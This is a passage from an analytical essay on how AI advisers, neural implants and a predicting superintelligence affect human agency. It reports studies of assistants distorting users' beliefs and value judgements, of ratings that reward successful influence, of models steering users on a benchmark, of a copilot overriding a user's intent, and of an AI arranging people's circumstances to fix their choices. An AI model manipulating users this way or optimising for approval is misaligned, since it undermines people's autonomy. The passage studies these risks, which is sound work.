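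Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the AI, but this rules out helping her improve on what would have happened anyway. Another forbids any departure from that natural course, which in most of their examples leaves inaction as the AI's only option. The most cautious, which they call ParetoUD, accepts only policies that every version of the person would find at least as good as inaction, then chooses one that no other acceptable policy improves on. For Bob, only inaction qualifies, because his natural self objects to every conspiracy theory. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks bad influence or is too cautious to be much use.

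We also can't tell from the numbers which influence is bad. Suppose Bob hates running, but one run would be enough to make him love it. He scores the first run at −100 and each later one at +100, so the sums are the same as before, but many people would now want the AI to get him to run. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with other versions of Bob's story. We would want to know whether he had asked for encouragement, whether the AI lied to him, and whether he could stop. Those are Ammann's questions about the process. The model can't represent them directly, because people in it can score what happens to them but can't directly score how their preferences change.

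### What people ask of Claude

The model shows what an AI would have reason to do, but not how often current systems do it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of it in 1.5 million conversations between ordinary users and Anthropic's model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. The team used AI models to sort and grade the conversations so that no one had to read private messages, then checked the grades against human ratings on a smaller set. More than 95 per cent of the AI grades were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale.

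They count someone as disempowered in a situation to the extent that she believes false things about it, makes value judgements that are not authentically hers, or acts against her values. A single transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so they mostly measured the *potential* for these harms. For example, a conversation had potential for distorted value judgements if the user handed moral questions to Claude and Claude answered them.

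Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate cases were more frequent and varied greatly by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software.

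In the conversations about values, which are the most relevant here, users asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude sometimes called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, without asking what she wanted from a relationship. In most of these conversations, the users asked for the verdict, and they rarely argued with it. This makes them different from Elsa, whom the cult tried to influence, but also from Daniel, who wanted to hear the music for himself.

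Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have taken on false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted in ways that seemed to go against their values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written, making comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no case in which a user's value judgements had become distorted.

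This last result is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The method could detect a distorted judgement only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Someone who has fully adopted Claude's view of her husband wouldn't notice a distortion to report. The study also treated each conversation separately, so if a user asked for one small judgement a week for a year, the sample would have included at most a couple of harmless-looking chats. The study provides good evidence about what people ask Claude to do for them, but very little about how they change.

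### What users reward

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. So did those in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, probably because those signs were often expressions of regret.

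We would expect this pattern from Carroll and colleagues' model. People give low ratings to influence they notice and regret, but are pleased with influence that has worked. A company that trained a model directly on these ratings would therefore reward successful influence. Some of the result may have more innocent explanations. A frightened user who asks for a firm answer and gets one may be grateful because it helped, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that many people may like to defer. Also, only some users give ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

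Anthropic doesn't train its models on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model, a system that learns to predict which answers people prefer and is used to guide training. This one was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as answers picked without it. So the preference model didn't make Claude more likely to take over people's judgement, as raw ratings might, but it did little to prevent it.

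The share of rated conversations with potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise took several months, and the people giving feedback may also have changed. The researchers don't claim to know the cause.

### A test for steering

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to test AI models on six behaviours that they think support human agency. For each behaviour, they had one AI model write 500 messages from invented users and another grade the replies of 25 models. One of the behaviours is avoiding value manipulation. In these tests, the user cares a great deal about something odd, such as palindromes, and faces a choice in which acting on that value would mean giving up a conventional benefit such as money. A model scores well if it accepts what the user values and helps him act on it,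 and badly if it steers him towards the conventional benefit.

The average score was low, at 42.1 per cent, but still the highest for any of the six behaviours. Meta's models averaged 56.2 per cent and xAI's 52.0. Anthropic's averaged 25.1, the lowest of any developer, although they did best overall across the six behaviours.

A low score probably doesn't always mean manipulation. If a friend told you he was turning down a well-paid job because the employer's name wasn't a palindrome, you would probably ask if he was sure. He could still ignore you, and he might be glad you asked. Sturgeon and colleagues chose strange values on purpose, because ordinary moral or political ones would have triggered the models' safety rules or raised questions about harm to others. As a result, the test covers the values that are most reasonable to question. It may not predict what a model does when a user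 says she would rather see her parents every week than be promoted.

Another of the six tests is closer to that. The user asks the model to make an important life decision for her and says she will act on the answer. Models scored an average of 39.2 per cent on leaving the decision to her. They typically hesitated, then recommended something anyway.

People disagreed a lot about how to grade the replies. When 468 online workers assessed 900 of them, the AI grader agreed with the workers' average better than individual workers did (0.58 against 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). That supports using the AI grader, though 0.58 is still only moderate agreement. The larger limitation is that each test consists of one message and one reply. The users are also invented and have no values that could change, so the benchmark can measure which models pressure people but not whether that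 pressure changes anyone's values.

### What experiments on people add

Randomized experiments can show that a system caused a change. Sturgeon and colleagues point to one by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This is the reverse of Bob's story, and most of us welcome it because people's beliefs became more accurate. If the AI used good evidence, they could also have checked what it told them. But the experiment tested beliefs about facts, so it doesn't show that an AI could talk someone out of caring about her career, or that such a change would last.

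Researchers have run larger experiments on social media, though with much simpler systems. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite one in which Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people and found that the emotions they expressed shifted, even though nobody had tried to argue with them. In another, before the 2018 American elections, researchers randomly chose some users to switch off Facebook. Those users followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This second design would suit studies of AI advisers, because it tests what happens when people lose an influence they have lived with for years. Such a study would still need to run far longer than one election campaign to reveal much about lasting values.

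### Assistants that look after a person's values

Some researchers want to change what an assistant tries to satisfy. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that a record of someone's choices mixes their values with their impulses, addictions and the pressure they are under. A system that learns from the record can't distinguish a wish for company from a habit of scrolling. They propose *thick models of value*, which also represent why a person cares about something and how it fits with the rest of their life.

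An assistant built on such a model would be a *value-stewardship agent*. If a user said she wanted to live healthily, it would ask what she cares about in being healthy. She might care more about having energy and enjoying exercise than about improving her blood tests. The assistant would record its understanding of her values in a form she could inspect and dispute, and would try not to sacrifice those values to whatever she wanted at the moment.

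Some evidence suggests that people will accept part of this. In one project described by Edelman and colleagues, a chatbot interviewed a representative sample of Americans about how ChatGPT should answer hard questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. When it asked what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, people who had begun with a slogan named considerations such as access to a trusted mentor. Of the participants, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won. But they were judging a collective decision about a chatbot, and nobody followed up to see whether the interviews had changed their values.

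The interview is also an opportunity to influence people. An assistant that asks "Isn't it really your family you care about?" may be helping its user notice what she already values, or it may be putting the idea in her head. Edelman and colleagues list how to distinguish moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question. This is the question their proposal most depends on. The proposal is also in some tension with Ammann's worry about value collapse, because a written list of someone's values could narrow her attention much as a step count does, especially if an assistant consults it every day. She would need to be able to change the list easily, including for reasons she can't yet put into words.

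### Limits on how far an AI may move someone

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems can't avoid influencing people, so designers should limit the influence. They find ParetoUD too cautious to be practical and object that full-stack alignment describes a goal without a mechanism for reaching it. They propose letting an AI try to improve a person's well-being under five constraints. The AI should not set her short-term wants against her long-term values, and she should still approve of what happened when she looks back at the end. The AI should also limit how much it changes her preferences, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

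The constraints partly make up for one another's weaknesses. Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve in hindsight, so the test of later approval alone wouldn't protect him, but the rule about factual beliefs would. Finley hasn't been told anything false about jazz, so Finley's protection would have to come from the limit on influence.

To apply this limit, designers compare a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those she would have under a baseline, such as having no AI or having a human tutor. The distance between the two at time *t* is Δ(*t*). It must never exceed a cap, δ, and the sum of all the distances over the period must stay within a budget, *B*:

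Δ(*t*) ≤ δ for every *t*, and Σₜ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they change. Suppose we score how much a woman cares about her career from 0 to 10 and set the cap at 1. An AI that moved her score by 0.9 overnight would stay within the cap. One that moved it by 0.01 a day would reach the cap after 100 days, even though she would have far more time to notice. A limit on speed would have to restrict how much Δ changes from one day to the next.

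Using expected preferences creates a second gap. If an AI is equally likely to raise her score by 3 or lower it by 3, her expected score stays the same and Δ is zero. The rule would then allow a system that reliably pushed people to one extreme or the other. Comparing the whole range of likely outcomes, not just the average, would close this gap.

These are fixable faults in what Kanwal and Tran present as a sketch. The harder problem is the baseline, since nobody can observe who a particular woman would have become without the AI. They also acknowledge that staying close to the baseline is a poor aim for someone whose life without the AI would include addiction or violence. They leave open how to measure preferences and how large the budget should be, and a company that set its own budget would have a reason to make it large.

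A budget also treats all influence alike. If an AI helps Daniel find recordings and explains what to listen for, it may change him more than the feed changes Finley, yet Daniel's change is more legitimate. It would make sense for the budget to allow more influence when a person has asked for the change and can stop it, and less when she hasn't noticed it.

### The daily adviser

The student who starts asking an AI adviser about train times at twenty is in much the same position as Finley. She chose the app freely, but she did not consent to becoming the person she is at thirty by accepting its terms. She also depends on it for more than Finley does on a video feed, because it both chooses what she sees and helps her interpret her friends and her job.

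Suppose she has one conversation a week about relationships or how to live, which comes to 520 in ten years. If 8 per cent of them had at least moderate potential for harm, as in the figures from Claude, that would be roughly 42 conversations. Her own number could easily be zero or several hundred, because the rate is an average over very different people in one week of 2025. A conversation with potential for harm also wouldn't necessarily change her. But she would probably like those 42 at least as much as the others, so neither she nor the company could identify them by how satisfied she was.

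If the company trains the adviser on her satisfaction at the time, or her approval afterwards, the adviser can get more reward by making her easier to please. If the company trains it to serve the tastes she had at twenty, she may never outgrow them. Carroll and colleagues found no objective that avoids both dangers and is still useful. Friends and parents also influence young people a great deal without a formula for doing it well, but they mostly don't earn more when she comes back to them, and she can usually see what they are hoping for.

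A sensible adviser could still be much less risky than the worst version. When she asks whether to drop a friend, it could ask what she wants from the friendship, then offer its opinion as one view among several. It could show her what it has concluded about her values and let her correct it. It could sometimes suggest things that don't fit her record, which would have helped George. None of these measures requires a theory of which values are best. Some users will find them annoying and rate them down, so a company that cares about these measures will have to keep them despite the ratings.

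She also needs a way to notice gradual change. At twenty, she could write down what matters to her and what she hopes will change, and keep it where the adviser can't edit it. She could then review it every year with someone who knows her, to see whether she can explain the differences. If she now cares less about money because she spent two years working in a hospice, she has her own reason for the change. If she has lost touch with four friends and the only reason she can remember is that the adviser thought each of them was bad for her, she has reason to call one of them.

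Her notes can't show whether the adviser caused the change, since most people change in their twenties. To find out, researchers would need to recruit several thousand new users, record their values, randomly assign them different versions of the adviser and question them again over several years. They could also pay some of them to stop using it for a few months, as in the Facebook study. Companies already test versions of their products on different groups of users, but usually to see which version people prefer.

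## Agency in people with implanted brain devices

Doctors have already followed some people through a technological change to their minds, though on a small scale. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (Kenneally, 2021) reports that at least 200,000 people worldwide have a neural implant. These implants treat illness or disability, and none gives superhuman recall. But some people have lived for years with a device that works inside or alongside their minds, and a few have then lost it.

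### How the devices work

A seizure-warning implant records brain activity without altering it. In NeuroVista's version, surgeons laid strips of electrodes on the surface of the brain and ran wires under the skin to a unit in the chest. The unit sent the recordings to a handheld device, and software learned the patterns that came before each patient's seizures. When the software detected those patterns, the handheld device showed a red light and beeped, and the patient decided whether to take a pill, lie down or carry on.

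Deep brain stimulation delivers electric current through electrodes placed deep inside the brain. Doctors use it mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. A clinician sets the strength and timing of the pulses, and the patient can switch the system off. A self-adjusting version also reads brain activity and responds to it. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (2024) describes a woman with severe depression who had such a device. It stimulated her brain only when activity in certain regions passed a threshold, a sign that symptoms were starting, so she didn't have to notice the symptoms or decide to treat them.

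A brain-computer interface picks up the signals a person produces when she tries to move or imagines moving, and uses them to move a cursor or a robotic arm. The signals are noisy, so some systems add an AI "copilot" that infers her likely goal and helps her reach it.

### Six people with a seizure warning

Fifteen Australians with drug-resistant epilepsy received the NeuroVista implant in its first human trial. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports open-ended interviews with six of them, five in person and one by email, about their epilepsy, sense of control and sense of self.

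Four of the six people felt more confident or more in control. One said he could push on and do what he wanted, such as playing cricket. A fifth ignored the warnings and carried on as before. The sixth, a woman who had never thought of herself as epileptic, said the constant red light and beeping made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do. She became depressed, as she had been before the trial.

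Rita Leggett was the most enthusiastic participant. She had lived with epilepsy since birth and had a seizure every week or so. When the light came on, she took medication in time for it to work, and Kenneally reports that she stopped having seizures. She told the interviewers that "with this device I found myself". Hannah Galvin, another participant Kenneally met, hated her device from the start. It flashed all the time because it was correctly predicting up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about.

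Galvin's case suggests that understanding more does not always help people take a fuller part in their lives. Her device gave her accurate information about her brain, but she could do little with it, and the information destroyed the self-image she had relied on. Leggett, by contrast, could act on each warning. Information seems to have supported agency when the person could do something useful with it.

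Patients can also feel more in control than they are. The device worked remarkably well for only three of the ten patients who completed the trial, so some of the others may have gained more confidence than its predictions justified. Gilbert and colleagues raise a similar worry about Leggett's feeling that nothing could stop her, though the device did work for her. They recommend preparing patients for changes in self-image and suggest that doctors might turn away those who already struggle to accept their illness. Preparing patients has little downside, but turning some away would exclude people who might have done well, and that suggestion is based largely on one patient's bad experience.

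### Losing the device

NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending $70 million, and Leggett had to give up her implant because no company would be left to help if the battery failed or the wound became infected. Six years after the operation, she wept when Kenneally asked about it. Galvin was enormously relieved to be rid of her implant.

*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) follows one participant over six years. She reported a greater capacity to act while she had the implant and lasting trauma after its removal. The paper describes this as possible evidence that the removal infringed her rights, because she lost capacities she had gained through the device.

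The loss of a part of herself is hard to separate from the return of an illness. Anyone whose seizures came back after three years would be distressed, even if she had thought of the implant only as a warning device. But a paralysed man who uses a brain-computer interface told Gilbert something similar. In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Gilbert quotes him as saying that losing the device would be like the trauma after his spinal injury, when he had to work out who he was again.

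Most devices are removed for more ordinary reasons. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications, of which 83 cited medical complications, most often infection. Only seven discussed identity. One described a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose stimulator did nothing for her symptoms but made her noticeably happier, and she asked to keep it on. Her doctors faced a real case of the problem with treatments that produce their own approval. Her happiness was a benefit, but it may also have been why she wanted the stimulation to continue.

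### Whether deep brain stimulation changes personality

Kenneally cites a French team's 2006 report that, two years after otherwise successful implants, 65 per cent of patients had experienced a breakdown in their marriage or relationship and 64 per cent wanted to leave their careers. One patient said he felt like an electronic doll. The figures are alarming, but without a comparison group they don't show how many of the couples would have separated anyway.

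Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, reviewed the research and found little evidence that basic traits, such as extraversion, change after the operation. But they found only one randomised trial, and most studies were too small to detect anything but large effects. Parkinson's itself can cause apathy and depression, the drugs for it can cause gambling and hypersexuality, and patients often take less medication after surgery. Any of these could be mistaken for an effect of the stimulation.

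Later studies point in different directions:

| Study | Who took part | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024) | 49 patients and their care partners, followed over time | More of the characteristics that patients had most feared losing |
| *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025) | 17 patients and their close relatives, looking back | 12 patients less extraverted, 11 more neurotic and 11 less conscientious |

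The 2024 study is larger and didn't depend on people remembering what a patient had been like years before. The 2025 study also included 15 patients who received medication through a pump instead of stimulation. Ten of them (67 per cent) said they had become less conscientious, compared with 65 per cent of the stimulation group, which suggests that the disease or the passing of time accounts for much of the change.

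Patients may not be the best judges of whether they have changed. In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor outcomes* (2023), patients and caregivers rated the patients' personalities similarly before deep brain stimulation surgery. Afterwards, caregivers rated the patients' apathy and disinhibition as significantly worse than the patients did. The caregivers might have been right, or some might have mistaken new confidence for disinhibition.

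Despite his interviews, Gilbert has questioned how much evidence there is that stimulation causes personality change. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, reply that the trials he and his co-authors call for may not be able to show whether stimulation causes such change directly. For example, a man whose tremor stops may go out more and argue more with a wife who used to look after him, and it is hard to tell whether the stimulation changed him directly or his new way of life did.

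The distinction is useful to his doctors, because they can often reverse a direct effect by adjusting the stimulation. It is less relevant to his consent, since he would want to know about a serious risk to his marriage either way. The evidence justifies telling patients that their personality might change, but not that it probably will. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* (2023) summarises one set of interviews with 11 patients and their caregivers, few of whom seemed aware of the possibility. Some later felt that the operation had brought back the person the patient used to be.

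For psychiatric patients, a change in personality may be part of recovery. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (2023) argues that suppressing obsessive thoughts can let people act more in line with their own wishes. The man who wants a treatment to make him care more about strangers is more like these patients than like people with Parkinson's, because he too wants the change for its own sake.

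### Whose action it is when an AI completes it

Psychologists measure the sense of agency by asking people whether they caused something, or by testing how far apart in time an action and its result seem to them. *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (2021) explains that people perceive a key press and the tone that follows as closer together when they press the key voluntarily than when the movement is involuntary.

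*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025) draws on experiments with a man paralysed in all four limbs. An implant decoded the hand movements he intended, and electrical stimulation of his muscles carried them out. In one experiment, he rated how much control he felt over each movement. Activity in his motor cortex depended on whether the feedback matched the movement he intended, and it rose and fell with his ratings. The researchers then studied brain rhythms before movement and also tested healthy people using scalp electrodes. The work suggests that people sense their agency partly by checking whether what happened fits what they were trying to do.

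That would be good news for AI copilots, which aim to produce the result the user wants. Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested one in 2025 with a wearable system that required no surgery. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes how the AI inferred what users intended and helped them move a cursor or a robotic arm. With its help, a participant with paralysis performed almost four times as well, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. He also used the arm to move coloured blocks to specific targets, which he could not do without the AI. The gain is large, but it comes from one person.

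This seems to be his action, since he wanted the blocks moved and the arm moved them. Similarly, a driver turns a corner even though power steering supplies most of the force. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (2014) cites research in which people who controlled the goal felt no less agency when they had less control over the detailed movements.

Inferring the goal is riskier than assisting with the movement. Suppose a copilot hands a paralysed woman her morning drink. Her brain signals alone identify the right cup 60 per cent of the time, and she wants coffee on nine mornings out of ten. When the signal points to tea, the probability that she really wants tea is

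(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.14.

So the copilot gives her coffee whether the signal points to coffee or tea. It is now right 90 per cent of the time instead of 60, but she never gets tea when she wants it. Following her signals alone would have given her tea on six in ten of those mornings.

The copilot has made the interface much better by the usual measure, but she has less agency as this report defines it, because her decisions no longer affect what she drinks. She might not notice for weeks, because the result would usually match her intention and feel like her own doing. The copilot could avoid this loss of agency by asking her whenever its guess conflicts with her signal, and by letting her cancel a movement. It would then be slower and would score lower on a test that only counted completed tasks.

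Users already have some trouble identifying the source of a mistake. The paralysed man in Gilbert's slides wondered whether he or the computer had "messed something up" when his score was lower than he expected. This uncertainty is more serious when the interface produces speech than when it moves a block, because an AI that finished a sentence wrongly could make a promise in the user's name. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (2024) discusses the difficulty of separating words someone wants to say aloud from words she is only thinking.

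### Human trials in 2026

In March 2026 China approved an implant called NEO, which helps paralysed people regain hand function. Zhao and Lin (2026) describe it in *Consent in flux* as the first invasive brain-computer interface approved anywhere for clinical use. In November, Neuralink said the American regulator had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a large study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had taken part in the company's research by then, but the implant remained experimental.

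People are also starting to use such implants at home for long periods. Tu (2026) finds in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* that the safety evidence has not kept up with this use. Patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, and long-term follow-up is incomplete.

### From patients to healthy people

One of the six people Gilbert and colleagues interviewed felt a serious loss of control, which shows that this can happen but not how common it is. Even if the six had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 64 per cent. They were also only the people Gilbert could find, and he told Kenneally that in several trials he had stopped hearing from patients who did badly.

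Studying more patients wouldn't make up for the ways they differ from healthy people. Leggett gained a life without weekly seizures, while a healthy woman who buys a memory implant runs similar surgical risks with nothing comparable to gain. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, add that studies of patients may not apply to consumers, who may use devices differently and without a doctor's supervision. They want governments to keep non-medical implants off the market until there is a reliable way to test their effects on the mind. Such a test would have to include healthy volunteers, who would still have to consent before the effects were known.

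Zhao and Lin think that the consent someone gives when she joins a trial should not settle everything that follows. She may agree then to have the device removed at the end, without yet knowing what living with it is like. They propose asking her again once she can control the device reliably, when it starts to affect her daily life, as the trial nears its end, and whenever she says she wants to keep it or have it removed. They would also let her leave the study without giving up the implant. If she has come to depend on it, she would keep it by default, provided this is safe and someone can maintain it.

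Much of this follows from ordinary medical ethics. Removing an implant is an operation, and a competent patient can refuse an operation even if she agreed to it three years earlier. She doesn't have to prove that the device has become part of her. But her refusal doesn't oblige anyone to supply batteries and software for life, and Leggett lacked that support. A company that sells memory implants could set aside money for maintenance and removal before the first operation, so that its customers can still choose whether to keep their implants if it goes bankrupt.

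Asking people again for consent is less reliable when the device affects what they want. The woman whose stimulator made her happier would probably have agreed to it every year. Where it is safe, doctors could also switch the device off temporarily and ask then. Stopping stimulation can cause a medical emergency in some people with Parkinson's, but a healthy person with an optional implant should usually be able to pause it safely.

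The man who takes a permanent treatment to care more about strangers can't switch it off. If a temporary version existed, he could try that first and decide about the permanent one after it wore off, when he had his old values back and could still remember the new ones.

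## Whether choices remain one's own when a superintelligence can predict and arrange them

Someone who takes a permanent treatment to make him care more about strangers can't undo it, so the decision needs to be his own. Whether it is may seem doubtful if a superintelligence knew a year earlier what he would decide, and more doubtful if it also chose whom he met and what he read during that year.

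Vladimir Nesov argues in two LessWrong posts, *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* (2024) and *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025), that knowing a decision in advance doesn't take it away from the person who makes it. Everything people do already obeys the laws of physics, and if those laws are deterministic, the state of the world before a person's birth settled what that person would choose. Compatibilists believe that people can still choose freely and be responsible for what they do. Nesov applies the same reasoning to a superintelligence that predicts people, simulates them or carries out their decisions.

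He also compares people to computer programs. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine code, often rearranging it heavily so that it runs faster. The computer's behavior still depends on the meaning of the original program, even if someone has deleted the text. Similarly, a superintelligence could run a person's mind on entirely different hardware, but it would still have to follow that person's reasoning to find out what they decide.

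### What a forecast can do

Suppose the AI shows the man a formal proof that he will take the treatment. He can read it and refuse, and then the proof was wrong. If he is contrary enough, no forecast he sees will come true, though the AI could still predict him correctly if it didn't show him the forecast.

Suppose a woman does whatever the AI forecasts, including taking or refusing a treatment. Either forecast would be accurate, so nothing about her settles which one the AI should make, and by picking one it decides for her. Nesov writes that this is "no way to live." He concludes that a superintelligence can help people achieve their aims but can't relieve them of deciding, because it can't find out what someone has decided while she waits for it to tell her.

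Readers pointed out that few people would resist as easily as the contrary man. A proof is only one of many influences on what someone does. An AI could make its forecast come true by controlling the other influences, or it could search for a proof that this particular man would find persuasive enough to obey.

### Life histories without interference

Nesov accepts that an AI could overpower someone by rewriting their brain or manipulating them strongly enough. In his view, that person is then no longer there, and what happens next isn't their decision. To tell when this has happened, we need some idea of what the person would decide if nothing overpowered them.

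Nesov therefore proposes a test that uses a huge number of detailed, imagined life histories for the same man, each with different events and influences, and excludes those in which something rewrites or overpowers him. Some of the remaining histories contain no superintelligence or brilliant swindler, while in others he gets mild help with thinking more clearly. Each history depends heavily on luck, but the whole collection depends only on what he is like, so an AI can't change it by arranging his actual circumstances. Taken together, his decisions in these histories show which decisions are legitimately his.

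The test is awkward to apply to the man's treatment. If a superintelligence invented the treatment, a history with no superintelligence probably doesn't contain it. We would have to add the treatment to the history and leave out the superintelligence's attempts to promote it. We would also have to ignore what he thinks after taking it, since by then it has changed him. Nesov wants the man's own decisions within the histories to settle most such details, including which histories count and how to combine them.

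Nesov also assumes a fair amount of goodwill from the superintelligence. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he writes that it could have non-coercion as one of its aims, and he concedes in the comments that his argument fails unless it cares about humanity at least a little. Freedom from coercion by the laws of physics requires no goodwill, because those laws have no aims.

Even with that goodwill, people might not get what they hope for. On Nesov's view, a person keeps their influence if the AI works out what they would decide and acts on it, even if they exist only in the AI's imagination. Nesov suspects this is "too unapologetically transhumanist" for most readers. Most people want to live to see the results of decisions about their lives, and this view doesn't require that.

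### An AI that arranges the circumstances

One reader of Nesov's first post agreed that a predicted choice is still a choice, but didn't find this very useful, because an AI that controlled the context of every decision could get people to decide whatever it wanted. They would still reason and choose, so the immediate cause of their actions would be inside them, but the ultimate cause would be the AI's plan. Another reader compared this to boiling a kettle. You control whether the water boils by lighting the stove, though you know very little about what each molecule is doing.

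A numerical example shows how arranging a choice differs from predicting it. Suppose the man's concern for strangers is scored from 0 to 10, and he asks for the treatment if that score plus the push from his circumstances is at least 10. In an ordinary year his circumstances happen to supply a push of 4, so he asks if his concern is 6 or more. An AI that knows both numbers can predict perfectly whether he will ask, without affecting him.

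Now suppose the AI can set the push anywhere from 0 to 9 and aims to make him ask. If his concern is 7, it supplies 3, perhaps by having him run into an old friend who loved the treatment. If his concern is 2, it supplies 8. He asks in both cases, and he would at any level of concern from 1 upwards. He weighs his reasons each time, but his concern for strangers now has almost no effect on what he does.

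The comparison with physics fails because a superintelligence, unlike the laws of nature, would have sent the man more friends to compensate if he had cared less about strangers.

Nesov answers that a man manipulated this strongly is no longer present. A reader asked him what exactly has gone, whether it would come back if the AI vanished, and why the same argument wouldn't rule out help from other people. She also imagined an AI that hacks a driverless taxi so that it bumps into her car just when she and its passenger are both ready to meet someone, which she saw as a fancier version of a friend seating two people together at dinner. The woman in the car is still there, and so is the man whom the AI nudged by 3, with his memories and most of his opinions. It seems more accurate to say that he made the choice and that the AI controlled which choice he made.

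### The manipulation argument

Philosophers have long argued about people whose choices are predicted and arranged by others. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Derk Pereboom describes Professor Plum, who is about to consider whether to kill White. Just before Plum begins, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have made that decision without their intervention. Yet Plum is often selfish anyway, he approves of the desire he acts on, and he could have resisted it if his reasons had been different. He therefore meets the conditions that many compatibilists set for responsibility.

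The argument has four cases, which De Marco and Cyr summarise in their survey of the debate:

| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates |
| 2 | Manipulators programmed him in advance to turn out this way |
| 3 | He grew up in a selfish society that taught him to |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world, with no manipulator |

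Pereboom thinks Plum doesn't deserve blame in the first case. He finds no difference between one case and the next that would make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the fourth case either, and that nobody does if determinism is true. Nesov reasons in the opposite direction, from the freedom we have under physics to the freedom we would have under a superintelligence.

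The compatibilist Michael McKenna also starts from ordinary life. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, by De Marco and Cyr, explains his view that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in the fourth case. If the cases really are alike, that person should keep an open mind about the first one too. McKenna supports this with examples of real people, such as new parents and religious converts, who change radically without foreseeing or controlling the change. We still hold them responsible for what they do.

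Other compatibilists accept that Plum isn't responsible in the first case but say the case differs from ordinary life. They often appeal to examples like Sally, a character invented by Alfred Mele. Sally is one of the gentlest people on Earth until psychologists erase her values overnight and implant a killer's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds that the desire fits her values perfectly, and does it. On one view of this kind, she isn't responsible because the psychologists bypassed her own capacity to form and judge her values. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, goes further and argues that directly manipulated behaviour isn't an exercise of the person's intentional agency. That is close to Nesov's claim that the person is no longer deciding.

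These replies work well for an AI that rewrites someone's brain, but less well for one that arranges his circumstances, because it gets its way by using his ability to reason. They also don't cover another of Mele's characters, Ernie. A goddess creates the embryo that becomes him because she has worked out that he will do a particular thing thirty years later. She never interferes with him again, so she doesn't bypass his ability to reason. A child whose genes and upbringing a superintelligence had planned would be much like Ernie. Nesov's test wouldn't help much either, since without the superintelligence a different child would probably have been born.

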